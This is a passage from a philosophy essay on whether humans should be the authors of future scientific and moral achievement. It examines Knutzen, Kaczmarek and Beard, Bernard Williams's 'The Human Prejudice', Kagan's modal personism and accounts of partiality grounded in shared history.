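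Masny assumes, without argument, that collective meaning exists and resembles individual meaning. If so, authorship matters, because on Wolf's view meaning requires active engagement. Humans who merely watched machines complete science would be engaged in some other project or in none, so the second future could contain less meaning for humanity than the first. But the minds of the fourth future would be engaged in science themselves, and would have as much collective meaning as humans would have had. Someone who wants meaning to exist, no matter who has it, has no reason yet to prefer the humans.

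### If somebody else crosses the line

Knutzen writes that humanity can make further progress in science only if "some future human beings carry the baton forward". It doesn't matter to him which human beings they are, but he never explains why they must be human. He doesn't say whether humanity would have succeeded if another species or a machine completed science, so any answer has to extend his argument. It helps to ask whether a relay team would still win if an outsider ran the last leg.

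Suppose the team is one runner short and recruits a woman from another town, who trains with the others and runs the last leg. The team has clearly won, just as a football club wins when a foreign striker scores the only goal. If human physicists invited an alien to join their laboratory and she completed their theory, humanity would have won too, because she adopted the team's goal, built on its work and had its consent. This would be true even if she finished after the last human had died, since Knutzen's early runners don't live to see the end either. But if the humans had run ten metres and she had run the remaining forty kilometres, most of the credit would be hers.

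Now suppose the team builds a robot to run the last leg. Judges would disqualify it in an ordinary relay, because a race is a game whose rules exclude easier ways of getting the baton to the line. Science has no such rule, so an astronomer can use a telescope and still get credit for a discovery. If the robot is only equipment, the humans have finished the race with its help, and how much credit they deserve depends on what they contributed, as it did for Clara and Daniel.

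If the robot is an agent, it isn't a teammate just because the team built it. Parents have children who grow up to run for rival clubs. The robot would have to join much as the woman from another town did, by taking up the team's goal and work, with the team's consent. She could have said no, however, whereas engineers gave the robot its goal. But human children don't choose their upbringing either, and some become scientists because their parents wanted it. A robot that could never give up the race would be more like equipment than one that could.

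This has the odd result that in the second future, where machines do the important work, the dead may have a better claim to the achievement than the living. Newton and Darwin ran early legs, so they share in the win if the machines build on their work. The humans alive at the finish may have run no leg at all, which would make them more like spectators.

Finally, a stranger may knowingly finish a project that others began, even though nobody asked her to. If she finds an unfinished novel in a dead author's desk and writes the last chapter, the author still deserves some credit for the finished book. Human scientists would deserve similar credit if visitors landed on an empty Earth, read what was in the libraries and completed physics from there. They would deserve none if the visitors had completed physics on their own planet without ever hearing of humans, because that would be a separate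 project and the human one would remain incomplete.

Yet somebody now comprehends nature, which was the goal. If all that matters is reaching the goal, humanity's extinction has caused no loss of the kind Knutzen describes. By the same reasoning, if aliens in a distant galaxy had finished science a billion years ago, humans would have no reason of that kind to do it today. That is hard to believe. Most people would still want humans to find out for themselves.

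Knutzen could say that it matters whether projects already under way reach their goals. If humans die out and the visitors finish, one project is completed and another is abandoned, whereas if humans finish and there are no visitors, a project is completed and none is abandoned. Someone could therefore prefer the human future without being partial to humans, and even a visitor from another galaxy could agree. This is probably the strongest case for human authorship that we can build from Knutzen's ideas.

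But the argument favours humans only because they have already started. If the visitors were halfway through science and humans had not yet begun, it would favour the visitors. If both were halfway through and only one could finish, it would favour neither. And if the visitors completed the human project, nobody would have abandoned anything. So the argument gives humans a reason to want successors who continue their work, and a weaker reason, if any, to do without successors.

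It isn't clear that the team is the human species. One of Knutzen's reviewers asked whose business is unfinished, since for much of history only privileged people in a few cultures did science. Knutzen answers that not everyone has to share a project for its failure to be a loss. That seems right, but if the team consists of those who contributed, it includes an alien recruit and excludes some humans. Finneron-Burns points out that if "humanity" means certain abilities and not a species, humanity could continue without any humans. On that definition, the alien may have been on the team before she was recruited.

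Science is also the easiest of Parfit's ideal goods for somebody else to finish, because the laws of nature are the same for everyone. Moral progress, however, does need humans, because visitors who arrived after humans were gone could not make human societies just, even if they were perfectly just to one another. Knutzen thinks this sort of project gives us no reason to keep the species going, but Masny's broader view could count it as a reason to do so.

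### Debts to the dead

People might also owe it to their ancestors to carry on. Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it. They say it would wrong the people who gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. According to Knutzen, Toby Ord also appeals to past people's sacrifices in *The Precipice* (2020), his book about threats to humanity's survival.

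Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Jeff is dying through no fault of his own, and a stranger, Michael, gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most people would think Jeff has wronged Michael. In general, Kaczmarek and Beard hold that if someone makes a great sacrifice she didn't have to make, and reasonably expects it to let others achieve a greater good, those others wrong her by failing to promote that good. They call this the "Unfinished Business Account", although it is about sacrifices rather than projects, which are the subject of Knutzen's view.

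Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). One of her objections is that nobody can betray a person's trust without a prior agreement, and we have no agreement with the dead. Suppose a woman gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen. Finneron-Burns thinks they have not betrayed the woman's trust.

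In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours betray her trust but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. They accept that nobody has to make a greater sacrifice than the original giver made. They also argue that how worthwhile a sacrifice is is a matter of degree. It can always become more worthwhile, and whether we have to make it so depends partly on how much we would have to give up.

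Finneron-Burns also objects that their argument assumes people benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that we already seem to believe this. People are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who helped prevent a nuclear launch during a Cold War false alarm. Many of them would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so he didn't make them better off than they would otherwise have been. Their gratitude makes sense if existing can be good for a person without being *better* for them than not existing. This is plausible, though they might simply be grateful that he saved so many other people.

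Even if we have such obligations, humans may not be the only ones who can fulfil them. Kaczmarek and Beard say that we wrong someone who made a sacrifice by ignoring the reasons it created, not by going against her wishes. Suppose a doctor ruins her health by testing a vaccine on herself, and hopes that a human will one day perfect it. If a machine perfects it from her notes, the vaccine saves the same patients, so her sacrifice is just as worthwhile as if a human had done the work. Her hope that a human would do it doesn't seem to create an obligation.

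Who benefits may matter more than who does the work. Soldiers who died so that their grandchildren could be free did not die for the freedom of unrelated minds in another galaxy. If humanity died out, however free those minds were, their freedom would not make the soldiers' deaths any more worthwhile. So this argument gives us a reason to want human descendants to exist and live well, which they do in both futures, but not much reason to want them to do the important work.

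Knutzen is "quite skeptical" that debts to the past can explain why extinction would be bad. He sets them aside, and his own view doesn't depend on them. Someone who thinks we owe Newton nothing can still want to know how physics turns out.

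## Bernard Williams's defence of favouring human beings

People who want humanity itself to finish its projects may simply feel loyal to their own species. Bernard Williams defended that loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from the end of his life that appeared in print only after he died in 2003. He distrusted grand moral theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory to capture, and he was especially hostile to utilitarianism. The lecture doesn't set out its argument in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

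1. There is no cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant.
2. Importance is always importance to someone, and human beings are important to human beings.
3. "It's a human being" works as a basic reason in human ethical thought. People act on it without relying on further facts about what humans can do.
4. Critics who demand a further justification want either a verdict from the cosmic point of view, which doesn't exist, or an appeal to some other human value, which would have no firmer foundation.
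5. So people can favour human beings for being human without being prejudiced.

Williams thinks concern for animals is part of a humane outlook, and that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. He doesn't conclude that humans are better than other creatures or may treat them however they like.

### Does the universe take sides?

Renaissance writers in the tradition of Petrarch praised humans as splendid, while Luther thought them hideously fallen. Both assumed that the human condition mattered in the scheme of things. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell assumed it too when he lamented how tiny and short-lived humans are, because humans can't fail a test of cosmic significance unless such a test exists. Williams mentions that Frank Ramsey was less impressed than his friends by the size of the universe.

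If there is no cosmic scale of importance, people who favour humans may mean only that humans matter more *to us*. Williams then turns this point against Peter Singer, who thinks that killing a person is especially serious because persons are rational and self-aware. Williams asks why those properties should count if being human doesn't. If they count because people prize them, being human should count too, because people also give it weight. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, he thinks the argument brings back the cosmic scale, along with the flattering idea that our abilities matter to the universe.

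The philosopher Guy Kahane challenged Williams's dismissal of cosmic importance in 2014, as Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) note in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. Kahane thinks humans could be cosmically important even if the universe has no attitude towards them, because their importance depends on how much of the universe's value is theirs. Similarly, the only well in a desert is important there even though the desert has no attitude towards it. On his view, humans might be very important if there is no other intelligent life.

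Williams would presumably deny that anything has value apart from the concerns of those who value it. But even if Kahane is right, his argument doesn't favour a human future. The minds in the fourth future, who live after humans are gone, would be just as important as humans are now if they were as valuable and as rare.

Williams's critics may not need a cosmic point of view. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of university teaching notes, seems right to point out that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view. Christopher Grau defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), but he allows that someone could simply value rationality and sentience and not humanity. Williams would reply only that this person's values have no firmer foundation than his own. So the first two premises put the two sides on an equal footing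 without showing which is right.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that the badness of pain gives people a reason to relieve it whether or not they care, whereas on Williams's view parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to. Williams does tie reasons to motives, but less crudely than this. He thinks a person has a reason to do something if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them, including loyalties and emotional habits. Grau adds that if some reasons hold whatever anyone cares about, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. Savulescu would have to show that pain can provide such reasons and that belonging to the same species can't.

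Many utilitarians try to correct for bias by imagining an Ideal Observer who knows everything and cares equally about everyone's suffering. Williams thinks that taking on all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide their actions would annihilate the planet if they could. Singer and Savulescu reply that they count happiness as well, so an observer would want to end the world only if it contained more misery than happiness. Grau answers that any observer who resembled a human would be in such torment that all the world's pleasures would be little consolation.

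Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument here. A utilitarian needs to know how much suffering there is, but doesn't need to feel it all. Williams also makes a milder claim, that nobody could care equally about all suffering and stay sane. That may well be true, but a limit on what humans can care about doesn't show which future would be best.

### The burning building

Williams supports his third premise with the example of a fire. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they mobilise as many resources as they can without first asking whether those inside are rational or self-aware. If Singer were right, Williams thinks, they would have to check each individual for the relevant properties.

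He also doubts that human abilities explain how people treat other species. Humans have language, literature and technology, but he finds it hard to see what these have to do with eating other animals and not one another. These abilities do not make it simply better that humans should flourish at the expense of insects, whose variety is as spectacular as anything evolution has produced.

One could object that the word "human" may matter to the rescuers only as evidence of other facts, since most human beings in a building are conscious and frightened, and have families waiting for them. But if the rescuers knew that the only one trapped was a newborn baby, or a man whose dementia had left him with no sense of himself, they would surely still go in. Neither is a person in Singer's sense, so these cases favour Williams, although both can still suffer.

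A permanently unconscious human is a harder case for Williams. According to the teaching notes, people would not make the same effort for someone in a permanent vegetative state. Savulescu makes a similar point about hospitals, where doctors disconnect feeding tubes from such patients and let people with severe brain damage die. He infers that what people really value are the characteristics that make someone a person.

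Grau replies that removing a feeding tube doesn't clearly show that nobody values the patient's life. If our practices reveal our values, we also have to consider practices that suggest the opposite. The philosopher Cora Diamond observed that people don't eat their dead, even though a corpse can't think or suffer. Elizabeth Anderson's example is that a child has a right to learn a language, but even the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't.

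The case of the unconscious patient shows that being human doesn't always justify every possible effort, but Williams needs only the weaker claim that it is always some reason to make an effort. Firefighters would probably carry the patient out if it was safe, and would risk less for a permanently unconscious dog. Diamond's example also helps him, because the dead gain nothing when we refuse to eat them. If being human can matter even when nobody benefits, perhaps a future without humans could be worse without being worse for anyone.

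Savulescu also objects more generally that species is arbitrary. It depends on who can breed with whom, or on chromosome structure, and neither seems morally significant. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. People would hardly care, so he concludes that species can't be what matters to them.

Grau answers that Williams means the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than biology and already has moral meaning. He takes this point from Diamond and from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Our silicon neighbours would still be human in the everyday sense, so it isn't surprising that nobody would mind. But if being human doesn't depend on biology, Williams's argument might also cover greatly changed descendants, or even machines that had lived among us for long enough, in which case it would no longer be an argument for favouring *Homo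 sapiens*.

### The comparison with racism

Williams's fourth premise is that favouring humans does not need the kind of justification that racists and sexists fail to give. He offers two reasons for treating the cases differently.

When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely said only "because he's black", but added false claims about intelligence or moral character. People who favour humans openly give being human as their reason and don't feel they have to add anything. Savulescu calls this difference a historical accident, since a racist could say only "because he's white", and a defender of humans could offer a bad excuse, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work in practice, and admitted that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. But then the difference gives his defence little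 support, since people can be racist without making excuses for it.

His other reason is better. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should "treat" "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. Other animals can't ask for justifications or understand them, so the only question humans can ask is how to treat them, and humans will always have to act as their trustees.

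Williams realises that this would not be true of intelligent aliens. He says that anyone who saw their arrival as merely a question of how we should treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem". So his best answer to the comparison with racism works for pigs but not for the minds of the fourth future, who could ask humans to explain themselves.

*Understanding Speciesism* answers the comparison differently. It defines speciesism as the view that being human is *enough* for full moral standing, and says that hardly anyone thinks it is *necessary*. People watching *Star Wars* readily accept a bar full of aliens as their moral equals. Speciesism in this sense is also not a convenient belief for the healthy adults who hold it, because it requires them to make great sacrifices for humans with severe mental disabilities. This version escapes the charge of racism only by giving up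 the preference for humans. If the aliens have full moral standing too, our being human is no reason to rank the first future above the fourth.

Jeff McMahan, a long-time vegetarian, was Williams's doctoral student for seven years. In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his supervisor, he recalls that he believed there were no good arguments for eating meat, but used to add that Williams must have some. When he finally read *The Human Prejudice*, he found it "a profound disappointment". He is willing to assume that belonging to the same species is a special relation, a little like being someone's parent, but he raises two difficulties.

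One is that special relations strengthen our reasons to help more than our reasons not to harm. McMahan has a much stronger reason to protect his own child than to protect a stranger, but his reason not to kill a stranger is almost as strong as his reason not to kill his child. So even if loyalty to humans justifies rescuing humans first, it doesn't justify harming nonhumans.

The other difficulty is that some relations matter more than others. McMahan places shared species close to shared race in importance, and far from parenthood. Pugh and colleagues give the example of a pier with two strangers drowning on one side and your brother drowning on the other. If you can't reach everyone, it seems permissible to save your brother. But if he were a stranger, you could not justify saving him instead of the other two by saying that he was of your race.

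Williams could say that sharing a species is a more significant relation than sharing a race. But then he would have to explain why, and his fourth premise is that he needs no such justification. This seems to be the weakest point in his defence. The comparison of the four futures requires less of that defence. The lives and discoveries in them are equally good, and nobody kills the humans, so even a weak loyalty to our species could decide which future we favour. It would probably not be enough if the successors' lives were much better than ours.

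### Kagan, Superman and people who might have been

Shelly Kagan defends speciesists without appealing to loyalty. He had long accepted Singer's charge against them, but in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) he argues that Singer fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. Singer relies on the principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration. François Jaquet, in a paper also called *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, thinks Kagan's criticism is best understood as a dilemma about what that principle means:

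- It could mean that equal interests always count equally. Then there are counterexamples. Many people think, for instance, that a murderer's wish to be free counts for less than an innocent prisoner's.
- It could mean that equal interests count equally unless there is a morally relevant difference. Then Singer has to show that species isn't such a difference, and that is what he was trying to prove.

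Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2015) that Kagan has misunderstood both the argument and the principle. Even if Kagan is right, he has shown only that one argument against speciesism fails, and he hasn't given anyone a reason to be a speciesist.

Kagan doesn't think most people are speciesists. In a lecture described in the Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he pointed out that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. Kagan thinks people care about personhood, and Superman is a person. Surveys could test this claim, but it doesn't readily explain why most people think humans who are not persons because of severe brain damage matter more than animals with the same mental abilities.

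Kagan explains this with a view he calls *modal personism*. As McMahan summarises it in *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015), a human with severe brain damage *could have been* a person if their early development had gone normally, whereas a dog could not have been one because of its genes. Kagan suggests that having had this possibility gives someone a higher moral status, though not as high as a person's.

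McMahan calls this the best defence so far of the idea that belonging to the human species matters, but isn't persuaded. Kagan's official definition covers only those who can no longer become persons. It leaves out healthy newborns, who still can, and so seems to rank them below babies born without most of their brains. McMahan finds that impossible to believe. If Kagan includes everyone who could still become a person, the view might also cover dogs, because scientists may one day be able to insert genes that make a dog's brain grow until, after several years, the dog becomes a person. It is also unclear why a lost possibility should matter at all. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* doubts that anyone can defend the view except by appealing to intuition, and Kagan himself isn't confident that it can be defended adequately.

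Modal personism doesn't help someone who wants a human future. Under modal personism, a brain-damaged human ranks above a dog, but human persons don't rank above alien persons. Superman would count for as much as a human person, and his discoveries would count for as much as ours.

### Visitors who mean well

In Williams's second thought experiment, intelligent aliens arrive on Earth. Kagan's view treats such beings as our equals. If they simply attack, as in the film *Independence Day*, humans will defend themselves and there isn't much to discuss. Williams therefore makes the aliens kind. In one version, their faces seem to seethe with worms, and all they want is to live rather closely with us.

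In a more troubling version, the aliens are reasonable and moderately good-looking, and have run peaceful societies for longer than humans have. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to instability, so they offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to split into collaborators, who accept, and resisters, who march under banners such as "Defend humanity".

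Williams compares the resisters to Basques who want to preserve their identity. The resisters are appealing to an ethical idea, loyalty to their species, and Williams thinks the main lesson of the story is that people already have this idea. They rely on it at the burning building, but they never need to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to *its* species.

Williams then supposes that the aliens study human history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who regards loyalty to humans as a prejudice might hesitate to agree, but couldn't be sure that the hesitation wasn't another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

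Grau quotes Singer's answer: "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could reach such a verdict, but if removing humans were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should accept it. Savulescu says self-interest could justify resistance even if morality didn't. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether an impartial *morality* could justify it. Savulescu also writes that there might be reason to save or create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line", which would be a reason to prefer the fourth future.

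The story supports Williams less than it seems to, because the aliens propose to remove people who want to live. Someone who does not care about species could join the resisters because they believe it is wrong to kill peaceful people for the sake of a better world. The same person would defend peaceful aliens against humans. To test loyalty alone, we would have to imagine that humans freely decided to have no more children and the aliens moved in after the last human had died. Many people would still find that sad, but far fewer would call for resistance.

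Another of Williams's remarks bears on more capable successors. He notices that critically minded people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans dominate every other species on Earth, but they would be the subordinate group beside the aliens or the Minds of the Culture. Someone could therefore dislike human solidarity when it is used to excuse factory farming and admire it in the resisters.

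### If the visitors are loyal too

If humans may favour humans for being human, the aliens can presumably favour their own kind for a similar reason. Robert Nozick accepted this in his 1983 review of Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights*. *Nozick's Libertarian Critique of Regan* (Milburn, 2018) reports that Nozick suggested that perhaps every species is entitled to give its own members more weight than an impartial judge would.

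This is not contradictory. Every parent at a school sports day may want their own child to win, and nobody thinks all but one of them must be mistaken. Their reasons are agent-relative, and so is the reason Williams and Nozick give to each species. A human can prefer the first future to the fourth, and one of the minds in the fourth can prefer the reverse, without either being mistaken. But humans couldn't then accuse the aliens of bias for wanting an alien future, and neither side could expect a neutral judge to agree with it.

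Symmetry therefore doesn't refute Williams, but it gives his view little support. The principle that any race may favour its own members is just as consistent, and most people reject it. His defence depends on whether the loyalties themselves are legitimate.

Nozick said little about why loyalty to a species would be justified. He wrote that we see every human as part of a rich tapestry of human history, achievements and family relations, whereas animals belong to a different one. He worried that scoundrels could also defend themselves by saying that some differences are too complicated to state. He also thought that the lack of a good theory of why species matters proved little, because hardly anyone had tried to produce one. Milburn notes that this excuse has since become a weakness. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2014 that if nobody has found a convincing reason by now,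 there probably isn't one.

Loyalty to humans has one advantage over the more familiar claim that humans matter most because they are the most intelligent. Nozick argued in 1974 that if our intelligence gives us the right to eat animals, visitors as far above us as we are above animals would have the right to eat us. Williams thought it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights if they tried. Loyalty to humans gives us no reason to give way to a more intelligent successor, as valuing humans for their intelligence might.

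Loyalty to one's own species still needs limits, just as parents may cheer for their own children but may not trip up the others. If McMahan is right about harming, humans may spend their resources on keeping humanity going but may not destroy other minds to do it, and the aliens would be under the same restriction. That restriction would often be enough for both species to coexist. Williams imagines that two very different species might agree not to attack each other and live far apart.

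If there were room for only one of them, however, loyalty would require each species to take the space for itself. They would need a fair way to decide, such as dividing the space or drawing lots, and a procedure is fair only if it favours neither side. So even people who think both loyalties are legitimate need some impartial principles to settle conflicts between them.

### Who puts out the fire

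In Williams's example of the burning building, it matters that the people inside are human, but not who rescues them. Alien firefighters who got everyone out would have done everything that loyalty to humans required. Someone could likewise accept Williams's whole argument and be content with the second future, in which machines do the important work and humans live well.

Williams defends care for human beings but says little about their achievements. He rejects the argument that it is simply better for culture and technology to flourish. People may think cultural development very important, he says, but this is "just another expression of the human prejudice". That remark is compatible with the idea that humans may care about their own culture in the same way they care about one another, though he doesn't develop it.

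The story of the kindly aliens comes closer to the question of authorship. The aliens would run human affairs better than humans do, and the resisters object even though nobody would suffer. They may be objecting only to the loss of their culture. But if the aliens promised to leave every language, festival and recipe alone and took over only the governments and laboratories, anyone who still resisted would want humans to do the governing and research themselves.

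Williams's argument needs the further premise that loyalty to a group includes wanting the group to do things, as well as wanting its members to flourish. Adding that achieving things is good for people would not be enough, since lives go equally well in all four futures. Loyalty to a nation often includes wanting the nation to do things. A Basque patriot may want Basques to run their own schools and write their own songs, even if outsiders could do both slightly better.

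It is less obvious that loyalty to a species works like this. Basques share a language and a way of life, but humans have no common language or government, and for most of history they didn't know that most other humans existed. Nozick's tapestry includes human achievements, but he mentions them to explain why humans should care about one another, not why humans should be the ones to achieve more.

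Ben, who cares about humans roughly as he cares about his family, ranked the first and second futures equally because his people flourish in both. Nothing Williams says gives him a reason to change that ranking. To rank them differently, he would have to come to believe that loyalty to his people means wanting them to do the work themselves.

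## Shared history and attachment as grounds for partiality

Ben cares about humans roughly as he cares about his family, but he has eaten thousands of meals with his family and will never meet most of the other eight billion or so humans. If it is permissible for him to favour them over equally deserving strangers of another species, something about his connection to them must explain why, though Williams didn't think any explanation was needed. Shared chromosomes seem to explain it no better than shared skin colour would.

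McMahan's argument in *The Limits of National Partiality* implies that Ben cannot justify favouring humans simply by caring about them more. A mother may put her son first because she is his mother, not because she happens to care about him, and she would still have duties to him if she felt nothing. If caring more were enough, racists could justify favouring their own race by pointing out how much they care about it. The justification therefore has to come from the relation itself, and it must allow people to favour their friends and families without also allowing them to favour their own race or sex.

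### Which relationships give reasons?

Samuel Scheffler starts from relationships that nearly everyone accepts. *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994), one of his lectures, distinguishes general duties, which we have to people as such, from special duties, which we have only to particular people because of our dealings or relationships with them. His argument for special duties, which Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, reconstruct in more detail, goes roughly as follows:

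1. Valuing a relationship for its own sake partly consists in seeing it as a source of special responsibilities to the other person.
2. So anyone who has good reason to value a relationship for its own sake has good reason to accept such responsibilities.
3. People do have good reason to value some of their relationships for their own sake.
4. So people have good reason to accept some special responsibilities.

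In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler explains that someone who values a relationship for its own sake is disposed to treat the other person's needs and wishes as reasons to act, including reasons she would not have had without the relationship. It would be odd to say that you valued a friendship for its own sake but that your friend's troubles meant no more to you than anyone else's.

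This argument is strong for friendship, because a sceptic would have to say that nobody has good reason to value their friends. It is less helpful for larger groups. Scheffler says a wife may value her marriage to an abusive husband without good reason, so valuing a relationship isn't enough to justify partiality. A racist who values belonging to his race presumably makes a similar mistake. To show that Ben doesn't, we need to know what makes a relationship worth valuing.

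Niko Kolodny grounds partiality in shared history. The philosopher Nina Brewer-Davis describes his example of two travellers. One gets help from many different people along the road, and owes each of them thanks but no lasting loyalty. The other gets the same help from a single companion. Kolodny thinks the second traveller has an open-ended reason to care about that companion, because a long history with one person calls for something like gratitude on a larger scale. This explains friendship well, but it doesn't support partiality toward one's race or species, since nobody has such a history with most members of either.

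Kolodny allows for a second kind of tie, between people who may never have met but who have a similar history with the same thing. Two people who have both spent years trying to cure cancer have a reason for solidarity. So Clara has a tie to a researcher on another continent who was looking for the same cure, but not to a human who never worked on it. She might also have this kind of tie to an alien who worked on the cure.

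Brewer-Davis doubts that Kolodny's principles pick out the right relationships. Kolodny excludes relationships between pirates because pirates come together to wrong other people. But Brewer-Davis imagines one pirate nursing another through scurvy, and the second carving the first a peg leg, and the two seem to owe each other some loyalty. She thinks shared histories matter because people who spend time together influence each other psychologically. If she is right, belonging to the same species is a poor basis for partiality, since most humans have hardly influenced one another.

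Simon Keller thinks this attention to relationships is misplaced. Parents who stay up with a sick child are thinking about the child, not about the value of parenthood. According to *The ethics of partiality* (Lange 2022), Keller holds that the reason to help comes from the individual's value, and the relationship only explains why it is a reason for one person and not another. Lange notes the objection that this seems to leave strangers with no claim on us. Keller's view also doesn't settle Ben's case. Human and alien strangers are both valuable individuals, so we would still have to ask whether sharing a species, like being a parent, can explain why someone's value gives one person a reason to help and not another.

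John Cottingham proposed a more general test in 1986, under which a form of partiality is justified if it would have a place in all or most plausible blueprints for human flourishing. Love and friendship pass easily, but partiality to one's own race or sex fails because the evidence suggests that people are more likely to flourish in societies that have given it up.

Pugh and colleagues point out that this makes the wrongness of racism depend on what its effects happen to be. If racial discrimination did help members of some society to flourish, Cottingham's test would seem to justify it. He could try to show that racism is bad for people under any conditions, but that would be hard to prove, since some people have lived comfortably in racist societies. Or he could say that the final value of the relationship, apart from anyone's welfare, justifies partiality. That would bring us back to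 Scheffler's question of which relationships have such value.

Cottingham also considered "planetism", partiality to creatures from one's own planet. He was doubtful about it, though he thought most people need some loyalty to a group wider than their friends. A nation or a religion could meet that need, so his test does not favor the species over other groups.

### What compatriots have done together

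Nations raise the same difficulty as the species, on a smaller scale, because a citizen never meets most other citizens. In *The justification of national partiality*, Hurka (1997) asks whether favouring compatriots is more like favouring one's family or one's race. His answer depends on what people have done together.

He thinks partiality has two bases, and Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) explain them with his examples in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*. The first is a shared history of interaction. If someone cloned a man's wife, the clone would have all her good qualities, but the man would have no reason to be partial to the clone, because he had no past with her. The second is that the relationship has produced something good. A former SS soldier has a long history with his old comrades, but it does not justify partiality toward them,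 since what they did together was evil.

Compatriots have little direct history with one another, but Hurka thinks they can make up for this by how much good they have done, for instance by creating a national health service. Partiality between them is therefore legitimate, though weaker than it would be between people who had done as much good and worked closely together.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu extend the argument to the species. Humans have produced science, art and culture, and have contributed a great deal to one another's welfare. On this view, Ana's question and Ben's are connected, because humans may favour one another partly for what they have achieved together. Authorship would then matter even to someone who thinks a proof is worth the same whoever finds it, since it would help explain whom that person may be loyal to.

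Hurka's account seems to give the right answers about race, though these depend on what each group has done, and the account does not rule out race as such. A white supremacist might claim that white people also built great things together. But the masons of Chartres did not work with Iceland's saga writers, and when people have organised themselves as a white race, it has mostly been to dominate others. McMahan notes that people accept solidarity among members of a race that others have oppressed. Hurka's account can explain this too, because those who struggled together for their rights share a good history.

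The reply to the white supremacist also threatens the case for partiality toward the human species. The masons of Chartres weren't working with the builders of Angkor Wat either. For most of history there was no project that all humans shared, and it is hard to see how people who did not know of one another could have produced anything together. The claim that humans share a project is more plausible for recent centuries. The numerals in every physics paper came from India to Europe by way of Arabic writers, and a vaccine may now depend on work in a dozen countries. Humanity may therefore be a better object of this kind of loyalty today than it was a thousand years ago.

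Humans have also done evil. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think most people believe the good outweighs it, but they acknowledge that Schopenhauer regarded human existence as a mistake and that David Benatar thinks it would be better if we had never existed. Anyone who gives full weight to the suffering of farm animals may be less sure that the good outweighs the evil. Still, families have shameful histories too, and few people conclude that sisters owe each other nothing because their grandparents grew rich from slavery. Hurka's SS soldier is an easy case because he and his comrades had come together to do evil.

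If we accept the argument, it explains why humans may favour one another, but like Williams's defence, it does not yet explain why they should make the next discovery themselves. Citizens can be proud of their health service and still be happy for foreign doctors to work in it.

But a relationship that consists in doing things together may not survive if people stop doing them. Members of a band that broke up forty years ago may still owe each other something, though less than when they were on tour. In the second future, humans could gradually become like the members of that band. This gives Ben his first reason to rank the first future above the second. It isn't a very strong reason, because people in the second future would still raise children and hold festivals together, which may be enough to sustain the relationship. It also only supports humans continuing to do some worthwhile things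 together, which doesn't require them to make every discovery themselves.

### An alien in the next room

Pugh and colleagues give the most detailed argument for partiality toward the species as such. They think that what moves the rescuers in Williams's burning building is that those trapped are persons, so they change the example to separate persons from humans. In both of their cases there is time to save only one individual:

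- *Case One.* A permanently unconscious human is in one room, and a benevolent alien who is a person is in another.
- *Case Two.* A human who is a person is in one room, and the same sort of alien is in another.

In Case One, they think we must save the alien because of her value as a person. That reason doesn't depend on our being persons too, so acting on it isn't partiality. In Case Two, they find it plausible that we may save the human. Since the two are equal as persons, any reason to choose the human must come from the human's relation to us.

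Case Two proves less than they suggest. When two people have equal claims and we can't save both, we may normally save either, perhaps because one door is closer. So being permitted to save the human doesn't show that we have a special reason to. We could test for such a reason by adding a second alien to the other room. Unlike saving your brother instead of two strangers, saving one unknown human instead of two aliens seems hard to defend. If it is indefensible, any reason our species gives us is far weaker than the reason a brother gives us.

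Pugh and colleagues would not be surprised, because they think the reason is weak. They agree with McMahan that species membership has no value in itself, but they think a shared history might. All humans, and only humans, share the history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. Chimpanzees share the earlier part of our biological history but not this part. Dogs have been part of our cultural history, but they didn't develop those abilities with us.

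This ground rules out partiality toward one's own race more firmly than Hurka's does, since no race has a separate history of learning to reason. It also includes people whom a history of science and art might leave out, such as members of a tribe with no outside contact. But it is a strange sort of shared history, because nobody alive took part in the evolution of language, whereas the soldier and his comrades did things together. We only inherited the results, so our tie to one another is like the tie between second cousins who have never met. People sometimes feel such a tie, but they rarely think it justifies much partiality.

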